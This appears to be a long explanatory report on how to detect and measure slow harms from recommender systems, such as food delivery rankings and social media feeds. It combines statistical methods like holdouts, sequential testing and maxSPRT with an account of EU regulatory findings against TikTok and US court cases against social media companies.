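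Outside the company, researchers survey a large panel of users repeatedly for years. They ask about experiences on several platforms to tell whether teenagers' sleep is getting worse everywhere or mainly among users of one app. They also measure depression and general wellbeing, which change too slowly for most product tests to detect. The panel includes extra people from groups at higher risk, and researchers in both parts of the system pay special attention to the heaviest 1%, or even 0.1%, of users.

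Some questions appear in both the company's surveys and the external ones, so that researchers can check one against the other. Lubin and colleagues also suggest that outsiders could use difference-in-differences to estimate how recent updates affected any outcome in the panel's surveys, including outcomes the company does not measure itself, such as depression. This would work only if enough panel members also belong to the holdout and privacy safeguards allow it.

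The main weakness of this design for measuring slow harm is that the holdouts are too short. In the earlier stock model, where 98% of the effect carries over each week, a constant exposure produces 41% of its long-run effect after six months and 65% after a year. Body weight responds even more slowly. A company could keep the short holdouts for routine decisions and add a smaller group that stays on an old version for three years.

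### What the design costs

The most obvious drawback is the loss of privacy. Panel members consent to the surveys, but people in a holdout usually don't know they are in one. Lubin and colleagues would have the company give outside researchers only totals and averages, with enough access to individual records on its own systems to audit those figures. That protects users fairly well but makes it harder to study how an individual's recommendations relate to their health.

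Withholding updates can also be unethical. If a company develops a feature that stops adults from contacting unknown children, it should not withhold that feature from 1% of children for a year. Lubin and colleagues therefore allow exemptions, but each one changes what the comparison measures. If both groups get every protective update but only one gets the other updates, the difference between the groups leaves out the benefits of the protective updates and can make the company's work as a whole look more harmful than it was. Researchers should publish a list of exemptions and evaluate those updates separately.

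Companies run experiments on their users without the individual consent that medical trials normally require. A court would have to accept that practice, and university researchers' ethics boards might reject it. The monitoring also needs money and expert staff for several years.

The design depends on a court or another overseer that can enforce it. Lubin and colleagues acknowledge that court-based remedies have gone wrong before. Critics say the American tobacco settlement did too little to reduce smoking, and some blame a settlement with opioid distributors for restricting the supply of medicines that treat addiction. Three of the ten people who wrote the proposal also advise an attorney general in social media litigation.

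In its case against Meta, New Mexico asked for an independent monitor, according to KANW's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M for youth harm abatement* (2026). The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, of which $9 million (1.6%) is for implementation, quality improvement and evaluation. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* reported that the product changes he ordered apply only to children in New Mexico and have no deadline, and that Meta has said it will appeal.

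### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Testing every month creates the same problem as testing many subgroups. With twelve independent monthly tests of a harmless system at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

The tests are independent if each uses new data on different people. If researchers instead add each month's data to the data they already have, the twelve tests overlap and tend to give the same result. This lowers the chance of a false alarm to roughly 20%, which is still four times the intended rate.

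Researchers can again divide the 5% by the number of tests, which gives each monthly result a threshold of 0.42%. This is stricter than necessary when the tests overlap. Alpha spending is more flexible because the team decides in advance how much of the 5% to use at each test. For a slow harm, it makes sense to use very little at first, because the effect will still be tiny. In the stock model, the effect after four weeks is about an eighth of the effect after a year.

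Frequent testing is an advantage if the analysis properly corrects for repeated tests. In *Continuous versus group sequential analysis*, Silva and Kulldorff compared schedules for monitoring drugs and vaccines and concluded that researchers should obtain data as often as possible and test whenever new data arrive.

These methods normally assume that data from earlier tests will not change, a problem that *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* addresses. Health records often arrive late. A delivery company's records also change when it refunds orders or deletes fraudulent accounts. Some teams at the Vaccine Safety Datalink waited 12 weeks so that the records would be nearly complete. A similar delay matters little for a harm that takes a year to develop.

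### How maxSPRT works

In 1945, Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, which lets researchers stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. They must choose the size of the increased risk to test for in advance, and if they choose badly, they may detect a real risk late or miss it. The maximised version, maxSPRT, uses whichever increase fits the data best.

Researchers first calculate how many cases they would expect if the product had no effect. When the observed number of cases, c, is higher than the expected number, e, a common form of the test compares the two as follows:

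log-likelihood ratio = c × ln(c/e) − (c − e)

If c is no higher than e, the ratio is zero, because the test is only for detecting harm. Before monitoring starts, the team sets a critical value based on the number of planned tests, the amount of data it expects at each test and the false-alarm rate it will accept. The team raises an alarm the first time the ratio exceeds that value.

Suppose the critical value is 3.5, and 18 people have had seizures by the end of one month when researchers expected 10. The log-likelihood ratio is 18 × ln(1.8) − 8 = 2.6, so there is no alarm. A month later the running totals are 23 observed and 12 expected, and the ratio is 4.0, which triggers an alarm. A total of 23 cases is about 53 times as likely with nearly double the normal risk as with the normal risk.

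The correction accounts only for chance. If the people who receive a vaccine are already more likely to fall ill, more data will make a false alarm more likely. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* therefore combines maxSPRT with an adjustment for systematic error. Recommender companies can avoid much of this problem by randomising, but outsiders who monitor towns or survey panels can't.

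MaxSPRT is also poorly suited to harms that start late, because it counts all cases from the start of monitoring. Suppose researchers expect 100 new cases of depression a month among an app's users, and the app has no effect for six months but then raises the number by 12%. At the end of the year the ratio is 2.1. Counting only the last six months would give 4.2, which is enough to raise an alarm. Researchers could plan to exclude the early months from some of the tests, but they would have to allow for the extra tests when setting the critical value.

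### What drug and vaccine monitoring has achieved

*Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* reports a test of maxSPRT on five drugs with known risks and two harmless comparison drugs, using six years of records from about eight million members of American health plans. The method detected the risk for four of the five drugs and raised no alarm for the comparison drugs. A recommender company could check its monitoring in the same way, by replaying old experiments whose results it already knows. The sleep-reminder campaign in China, which increased late-night use, would be a good test case.

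The Vaccine Safety Datalink has used rapid, repeated testing since 2005. It linked a combined measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox vaccine to seizures in young children, a finding that led to a shift towards giving the chickenpox vaccine separately. When doctors and patients reported a growing number of cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, it found no link between the disorder and a new meningitis vaccine, and vaccination continued.

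*Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025) reviews 18 recent vaccine studies that used this approach. All of the reviewers work for the vaccine maker Pfizer. They describe an alarm about the shingles vaccine Shingrix, which at first seemed to increase the risk of Guillain–Barré syndrome fivefold, but the increase did not last as more data came in. Early users of a product can differ from later ones, and publicity can lead people to report more symptoms. Only a third of the 18 studies followed their rapid tests with a more rigorous analysis.

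Gandhi and colleagues found no use of the method for products other than vaccines. They suggest that it suits vaccines because exposure is brief and side effects usually appear soon afterwards, whereas cancer or kidney damage can take months or years. Recommenders are among the harder cases because exposure is continuous and the harm is slow. Sequential tests are therefore most useful for early measures such as late-night viewing or energy purchased, with direct measurements of health at longer intervals.

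The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs a larger system called Sentinel. The Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025) reports that Sentinel covers 128.7 million people currently enrolled in health insurance. The insurers keep their own records but convert them to a common format. When the FDA has a question, Sentinel sends the same program to each insurer, which runs it and returns only summary results.

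A health regulator could monitor delivery apps in this way, sending the same program to every company and combining the results without collecting anyone's order history. This would be harder than monitoring drugs through Sentinel, because delivery companies would be reporting on their own products, while Sentinel's insurers don't make the drugs. The regulator would therefore have to audit the companies' records.

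Most of Sentinel's work does not lead to action. Since 2016 it has completed 784 analyses, including many that only described how people used a drug, and contributed to 12 changes to drug labels and one withdrawal, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025). When Sentinel began searching routinely for unexpected side effects, two of the early analyses produced statistically significant alerts. The FDA looked into both and decided neither needed a full evaluation.

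Slow harms are hard to detect even at this scale. Between 2022 and 2024, the FDA judged Sentinel's main system inadequate for 25 safety concerns, most of them about cancer, partly because it did not follow patients for long enough. Americans often change insurers, which breaks up their records. People change apps even more easily, so researchers who want to follow them for years need a panel that does not depend on any one company.

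### When the system changes during monitoring

An estimate of harm applies to the versions of a recommender that people used during the study. If the company retrains the model every day and redesigns it twice a year, the estimate gradually stops applying. Researchers should record the version with every estimate and set an expiry date, perhaps a year later. They should repeat the measurement early if the recommendations change noticeably, for example if the share of fried food on the first screen rises by more than five percentage points.

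Overlapping holdouts help keep estimates current. A company could start a new holdout every January and keep each one for three years. The difference between people on the January 2027 version and people on the January 2028 version would show the effect of the changes made in 2027. Comparing the newest holdout with users of the current version would show the effect of the changes made since that holdout began.

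A monitoring team should also add up the annual results, because a series of small harms can go undetected in every annual test. Suppose each year's updates add 40 grams to customers' average weight, and each annual estimate has a standard error of 30 grams. No single year's result is significant. After five years, the total is 200 grams, with a standard error of about 67 grams if the annual estimates are independent. The total is then about three standard errors above zero. Adding the estimates assumes that each year's changes would have had the same effect without the earlier ones, which may not be true. The team could check the total by keeping a small group on the original version for all five years.

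### When the holdout learns from everyone else

A holdout group kept on an old ranking may still be affected by the new one if both rankings use a model that learns from all users. Brennan, Lin and colleagues call this symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). They examined an experiment in which a large recommender promoted recently published items in some countries but not in others. Among the countries without the change, those whose users had more similar tastes to users in the treated countries also began to engage more with recent items, probably because the treated users' clicks helped the shared model identify good new items. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive because it is a correlation between countries.

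Training the holdout's model only on the holdout's own data prevents this, but the model may then make worse recommendations because it has so little data. To account for this, a company can create a second random group of the same size that gets the new ranking, also trained only on that group's data. Comparing the two groups isolates the effect of the change in design. Everyone else gets the new ranking trained on the full data and is left out of the comparison. Both groups' models perform somewhat worse than the full-data model, so the estimated effect may differ from the effect on ordinary users.

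Brennan and colleagues also simulated two alternatives. One divides the items as well as the users, so neither group's choices affect what the other can see. It reduced the bias most in their main simulation, but it would not suit a delivery app, because hiding half the restaurants would itself change what people eat. The other assigns each cluster of similar users to a single version. It removed less of the bias and made the estimates less precise, but it did not deprive the models of data.

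Separate training does not remove the effects of contact between people, such as late-night messages from friends who have the new feed. A company could assign people to groups by household when measuring effects on diet and by town when measuring effects on teenagers' sleep.

### When the number improves but the harm does not

Once a measure has consequences, a company has a reason to improve its score whether or not the harm falls, and its engineers may do so without intending to deceive anyone. Suppose a regulator judges a delivery app by the energy in an average order. The app starts to suggest smaller meals, and the average falls from 1,100 to 900 kcal. If customers then order five times a month instead of four, their monthly total rises from 4,400 to 4,500 kcal. Similarly, a video company with a target for reducing use between 1 and 5 a.m. could meet it by shifting viewing to the hour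 after midnight.

Better measures close some of these gaps. Total energy per customer, counting those who order nothing as zero, is harder to manipulate than energy per order. An outside team should fix the definitions, draw the sample and check the results against raw logs. It could also keep a few survey questions confidential so the company cannot design a product around them.

The two-part system of Lubin and colleagues allows researchers to check the company's own survey against an independent panel. If the survey shows that bad experiences have halved while the panel shows no change, researchers should look for differences in wording, sampling or definitions before crediting the company with an improvement. The company may still be right, because panel members also use other apps. But a real reduction in harm should eventually appear in a measure that the company does not control.

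### A delivery app from first alarm to a new ranking

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a food delivery company with five million customers introduces a new personalised ranking. It keeps the older ranking for a random 50,000 customers and gives another 50,000 the new ranking trained only on their own data. Each month, an outside team calculates how many calories each group orders through the app, both for all its customers and separately for the tenth who ordered most in the year before the change.

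The team fixes its rules in advance. Testing two groups every month for a year makes 24 tests, so the team sets the alarm at 3.08 standard errors to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at or below 5%. An alarm pauses the rollout in other countries. The company must change the ranking if a second study estimates a lasting increase of at least 12 kcal a day in energy intake from all takeaway food. By the rule of thumb from Hall and colleagues' metabolic model, an increase of 12 kcal a day would eventually add half a kilogram of body weight.

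The table shows the extra kcal a day ordered by customers with the new ranking, with the number of standard errors in brackets.

| Month | All customers | Heaviest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 (0.8) | 5 (0.7) |
| 2 | 2.1 (1.7) | 11 (1.6) |
| 3 | 3.0 (2.4) | 17 (2.4) |
| 4 | 4.2 (3.3) | 24 (3.4) |

An uncorrected test, with a threshold of 1.96, would have raised the alarm in month 3. The correction delays the alarm by a month, which is acceptable because it also makes false alarms far less common. The average customer's increase is too small to reach the limit, but the heaviest tenth of customers account for more than half of the total.

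The team first checks for mistakes. It confirms that the app recorded orders in the same way for both groups and that both groups had the same discounts. As a negative control, it compares how many customers in each group changed their address, which the ranking should not affect, and finds no difference.

It then runs a second study in a country that does not yet have the new ranking. Of 20,000 heavy users of the app who agree to take part, a randomly chosen half receive the new ranking for four months. This group orders 21 kcal a day more through the app than the other half (95% interval 11 to 31). A figure below the earlier estimate of 24 kcal is not surprising, because a result is more likely to cross an alarm threshold when chance has pushed it up. A survey suggests that a third of the extra food replaced takeaways from elsewhere. The net increase is therefore about 14 kcal a day, enough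 to eventually raise body weight by about 0.6 kg.

This estimate is above the limit, though the true figure could be below it. Changing a ranking is easy and reversible, so the rule requires the company to act on the best estimate. The company could reasonably argue for weighing people first, but the expected difference in weight after four months is only about 100 grams, and a clear answer might take three years. Stopping early does leave the long-term effect on weight unknown.

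Engineers find that two parts of the new ranking together push discounted fast food up the list in the evening. Removing either one alone makes little difference, so they remove both. The team then randomly assigns 40,000 heavy customers in the original country to either the revised ranking or the older one. Simply comparing orders before and after the revision could mislead, because habits formed under the withdrawn ranking may take months to fade and the seasons also affect what people order.

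After four months, customers with the revised ranking order 5 kcal a day more than those with the older one (interval −2 to 12). If a third of any increase still replaces other takeaways, the limit of 12 kcal from all sources corresponds to 18 kcal through the app. The whole interval is below that limit. With only 5,000 people in each group, as in the first comparison, the interval would have been −9 to 19, too wide to rule out a harmful increase.

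The company can now give everyone the revised ranking. The team starts a new holdout on the same day and asks some of the people in it to weigh themselves every six months for three years.

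## What regulators and courts require and accept as evidence

The delivery company in the last example monitors its ranking far more closely than the law requires. The closest legal duties are in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. American courts have had to decide whether platforms have already harmed people. So far, neither EU regulators nor American courts have required an estimate of how much long-term harm a recommender causes.

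### Duties of the largest platforms

The DSA's strictest rules cover platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. Besides giving researchers access to data, these companies have five duties relevant to slow harm.

| Article | What the company must do | What it means for measuring harm |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | Assess systemic risks at least once a year, and before launching features likely to affect those risks critically | The company has to consider how severe and how probable each risk is |
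| 35 | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks | The measures have to work |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit at least once a year | Auditors check whether the company met its duties, not whether users are well |
| 38 | Offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling | Users can switch, but the company need not compare the two versions |
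| 42 | Publish the risk assessment, the measures and the audit | Outsiders can read what the company measured, except for confidential parts |

None of these duties requires a causal estimate of long-term harm. Article 34 covers "actual or foreseeable" negative effects, including serious consequences for physical and mental well-being. Companies have to assess some risks before they launch a feature, when no long-term data can exist.

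Article 35 comes closest to requiring causal evidence, because judging whether a measure is effective requires knowing what would have happened without it. Isola (2026) argues in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that a measure against harmful repetitive recommendations is effective if it reduces how often and for how long users receive them. This is a causal question about exposure rather than health, and a platform could answer it with an A/B test in a few weeks.

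To comply with Article 38 of the DSA, a company may have already built a feed without profiling, which can serve as the comparison feed in a long-term experiment. But the company would have to assign users to that feed at random, or at least invite a random selection of them to try it, and the DSA requires neither.

### How TikTok rated its own risk

TikTok's 2025 risk assessment shows how a company can go through these steps without measuring the harm. According to Isola, TikTok acknowledges that repeatedly watching what it calls "Concentrated Content" may damage well-being, even when every video follows its rules. TikTok groups this risk with others, such as extended use and social comparison, and rates the whole group together as "Medium-High" in severity and "Likely" in probability. It rates the risk remaining after its safeguards as "Medium".

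The main safeguard is dispersion, which means the software avoids recommending a series of similar videos on certain themes. TikTok does not disclose how much repetition it tolerates. To support the "Medium" rating, it cites the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola objects that dispersion deals with videos that break no rule, so the number of removals does not show whether dispersion works. If a teenager watched two hundred permitted videos about dieting, that number would not change.

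Isola also found little information in the assessment about what users see after a first video on a sensitive theme, such as how often similar videos follow or whether they become more extreme. Researchers have measured such sequences on YouTube with test accounts, and TikTok could do it far more accurately with its own logs.

### The finding on addictive design

The European Commission, which enforces these duties, opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024, according to IT-Online. On 6 February 2026, it preliminarily found that the app's addictive design breaks the DSA. The finding covers infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender.

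The European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok did not adequately assess how its design features could harm users' physical and mental well-being, and that it disregarded signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission also considers TikTok's safeguards too weak, because users can easily dismiss the screen-time tools and parents need time and skill to set up parental controls.

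The Commission is therefore criticising TikTok for ignoring early measures that an app can calculate from its own logs, not for lacking a three-year trial. These measures are much like Meta's internal figure for teenagers' late-night use of Instagram.

The Commission drew its evidence from TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and documents, the company's answers to its questions, published research, and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them. In the same article, the internet researcher Tama Leaver predicts that the American version of TikTok, which came under new ownership in January 2026, will work quite differently from the others. Findings about the European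 app may therefore not apply to it.

### The finding on rabbit holes

The second finding, on 6 November 2026, concerns the recommender itself. In a "rabbit hole", a feed responds to someone's interest in a theme by showing more and more of it. The Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its For You feed leads people into rabbit holes about sadness, isolation or body image, and had not taken effective measures against them.

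*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that EU officials studied some 20,000 videos and TikTok's own data and documents, and consulted psychiatrists, psychologists and specialists in system design. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as those in the "what I eat in a day" trend. They concluded that dispersion is ineffective, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. They said they had not needed the exact algorithm for their tests.

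The Commission's tests seem to provide good evidence about exposure, since investigators can see whether a feed returns to a theme after a user rejects it. They provide weaker evidence about health. One official said that a chain of hundreds or thousands of similar videos harms mental well-being, but the evidence officials described does not compare people who had such a feed with similar people who had a different one. Independent researchers also can't repeat the tests, because the Commission keeps its methods secret to prevent platforms from preparing for them.

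*European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users say they want, stop using viewing time as a signal, make the controls easier to find and test the algorithm regularly. A TikTok spokesperson called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distort how the platform works.

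Neither finding is final. TikTok can examine the Commission's files and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Isola told Stokel-Walker in February that the process had taken a year or more in earlier cases.

### One verdict in Los Angeles

Thousands of American lawsuits accuse social media companies of designing their products to addict children. California's state courts have coordinated many of the individual claims and are trying a few as test cases. The first trial ended in Los Angeles on 25 March 2026, when a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to Kaley, a 20-year-old woman who had used social media compulsively since she was a small child. The jury awarded her $6 million, of which Meta owes 70%.

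Jurors had to decide whether the companies should have known that their platforms endangered children, whether they had designed the platforms negligently, and whether the platforms were a "substantial factor" in Kaley's mental health problems, according to Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. In California, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. A platform could therefore still be liable even if an unhappy home or bullying at school also contributed.

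American courts in such cases usually distinguish general causation, whether a product can cause this kind of illness, from specific causation, whether it caused the plaintiff's illness. Experts typically address the first with studies of many people, and judge the second from the plaintiff's history and by considering other causes. The judge can exclude experts whose methods are unreliable before a jury hears them. The research on general causation includes the disputed surveys and short experiments on adolescents' well-being, few of which isolate the effect of a recommender.

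The verdict does not show which experts the jurors believed. They deliberated for more than 40 hours and told the judge they were struggling to agree about one of the companies. They did not have to estimate how much of Kaley's illness the platforms caused, or separate the effect of ranking from that of autoplay or contact with other users. In June, the judge rejected the companies' request to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July.

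### Settlements instead of rulings

No other jury in the California cases had reached a verdict by early November. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026) reports that the next two teenagers whose cases the court selected each either settled or dropped their claims, but does not specify which.

 

The second trial, which began in late October, concerned two girls aged 16 and 18. They had started using YouTube as early as age 3 and the other platforms at around 9, and blamed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll for their compulsive habits. Much of the alleged harm would therefore have come from older versions of the apps. The companies denied designing their platforms to addict young people. TikTok, YouTube and Meta settled first, and Snap settled on 2 November during jury selection, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

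School districts have brought their own claims in federal court, seeking to recover what they spend on pupils' mental health. The first district chosen for trial settled with all the companies. In August, Meta also agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its child-safety measures to end a trial in a lawsuit brought by American states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Claims Journal later reported that the settlement was worth up to $18 billion and covered nearly every state and territory.

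These sums are not estimates of harm. A company may settle because it expects to lose, because a trial would expose internal documents, or because thousands of similar claims are pending. A settlement also ends the case before a court has weighed the evidence on causation.

### New Mexico's case against Meta

In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties for breaking the state's consumer protection law. That part of the case was about whether Meta had misled the public, so the state did not have to prove that Meta's apps had made any particular child ill.

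The judge then decided the state's claim of public nuisance, a legal category for harm to a whole community. He likened Meta's platforms to factories (ABC News, *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta*, 2026) and found that they were a "significant contributing factor" to the mental health crisis among the state's young people (The Piñon Post, *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund*, 2026). He ordered Meta to pay $567 million, including $420 million for treatment. Meta plans to appeal.

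The finding concerns a population, so the judge did not have to identify which teenagers Meta had harmed. But a scientist would want to know the share of depression cases involved, and "significant contributing factor" could describe 5% of them or 50%.

New Mexico had also asked for changes to Meta's recommendation systems. The judge refused to order them because they might conflict with the constitutional right to free speech and with Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The European Commission, by contrast, can require a company to change its ranking without proving that the ranking has made anyone ill.

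### Three standards for the same evidence

A regulator, a court and a scientist can draw different conclusions from the same result without any of them making a mistake. Suppose the three-year trial of a delivery app finds that personalised ranking adds 0.3 kg to customers' average weight, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.65 kg.

| Standard | Question | Answer for the delivery app |
|---|---|---|
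| Plausible risk | Could the ranking harm people? | Yes, even before the trial, because list order affects choice and many of the dishes are unhealthy |
| More likely than not | Has it probably harmed people? | Probably yes for some weight gain (95%), probably no for 0.5 kg or more (13%) |
| Scientific estimate | How large is the effect, and how uncertain is it? | 0.3 kg, but anything from a tiny loss to a gain of 0.65 kg fits the data |

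The percentages assume that every effect size was equally likely before the trial. The company could truthfully report finding no statistically significant effect, while a judge could reasonably conclude that the ranking had probably made customers heavier. The usual 5% test is much stricter about false alarms than a civil court is.

The probabilities account only for chance, which is enough for a good randomised trial but not for most other studies. Excluding the first group of colleges, the estimated effect of Facebook's arrival on students' mental health was 0.059 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.040. The same calculation gives a 93% chance that Facebook did harm, but that figure doesn't account for the main objection to the study, which is that students' mental health might have followed different trends across the colleges even without Facebook. A court that uses such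 figures has to judge the design of the study as well as its result. Even a good trial of the delivery app would not be enough for one customer to prove that the ranking caused their diabetes.

### Acting early or waiting

Whether a plausible risk justifies action depends on the cost of being wrong. Let p be the probability that a ranking is harmful, B the net benefit of changing it if it is, and C the cost of changing it if it is harmless. Changing the ranking is worthwhile on average if:

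p > C / (B + C)

A 10% chance of harm is enough to justify intervening if the benefit of stopping a real harm would be nine times the loss from intervening when there is none. The civil courts' 50% threshold is right only when missing a real harm is as bad as intervening needlessly. A company can reverse a ranking change within days, so the loss from a needless change is often small. Banning a platform harms its users much more and calls for stronger evidence.

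Delay also allows cumulative harm to grow. A child who turned 13 on the day the Commission opened its proceedings against TikTok was 15 when it announced its finding on rabbit holes. In February, Amnesty International's *European Commission must urgently enforce landmark law to stop TikTok’s addictive harms* (2026) called for faster enforcement, citing its own research on the For You feed. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) points out that the November finding was the fifth preliminary finding in the case, that TikTok has yet to face far-reaching consequences and that the Commission could already intervene. The DSA allows the Commission to order temporary measures in urgent cases if there is a risk of serious damage to users and the company appears to have broken the rules.

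The best argument for waiting is that a remedy can fail or backfire. China's campaign to get people to go to bed increased late-night use, and many Australian teenagers kept using the platforms the law had barred them from. If TikTok stopped using viewing time to choose videos, it might give more weight to likes, and someone who likes sad videos could still be shown many of them. An ineffective rule can also reassure parents and politicians enough to delay an effective one.

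This argument is much stronger against permanent, uniform rules than against a trial. TikTok could stop using viewing time to rank videos in some randomly chosen EU countries three months before it does so in the others. The Commission would learn within weeks whether repetition had fallen, though effects on mood might take longer than three months to appear. Regular testing is already one of the changes the Commission wants.

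Such tests need limits. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review, according to which the company excluded a control group of about 10% of its users from changes intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after the app had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. The changes might not have saved him, but the case shows why protective features need an exemption from holdouts. A company can instead compare two protective designs or, if it can't release a feature to everyone at once, introduce it in stages over a few weeks.

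The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would prohibit platforms from recommending content to children based on engagement alone. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision. To prove a violation, a regulator would need to show only how the recommender works, not its effects on anyone's health.

### Food delivery falls between the rules

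Delivery apps face much less scrutiny. Those with fewer than 45 million users in the EU have none of the five duties in the table, although the DSA requires all but small platforms to explain the main criteria their recommenders use. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2024 mapping review which found that nutrition policies rarely include delivery platforms either, and that only a few jurisdictions explicitly cover them in rules on food labelling, promotion and composition.

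Many of the existing rules apply to the restaurant rather than the app. Since 2018, American chains with at least 20 locations have had to display calories on their menus, including online ones. England has required the same of food businesses with at least 250 employees since April 2022. A small takeaway is exempt under both rules, even if it sells through an app with millions of customers. When a large chain's calorie counts are missing from an app, it may be unclear who is responsible. Gupta and colleagues say this is because platforms are intermediaries, and it is uncertain whether the law should treat them as food retailers, caterers or logistics companies.

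Even a perfect labelling rule would not change how an app ranks food. Britain restricts where physical shops can place unhealthy food, on the reasoning that people buy more of what they see first. The British trial with a simulated delivery app suggested that the top of an app's list is a similar position. But its results come from a single imaginary order, so they justify a test on a real app more than a permanent rule.

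Gupta and colleagues propose that governments require apps to list healthier options first by default and to display calories beside every item. They also suggest that companies report how much unhealthy food they sell and how many food promotions their customers see. The reporting rule would be the most useful for research on slow harm, particularly if companies had to give separate figures for their heaviest users and for each version of the ranking. Little would be lost by having the rule if the ranking turned out to be harmless.
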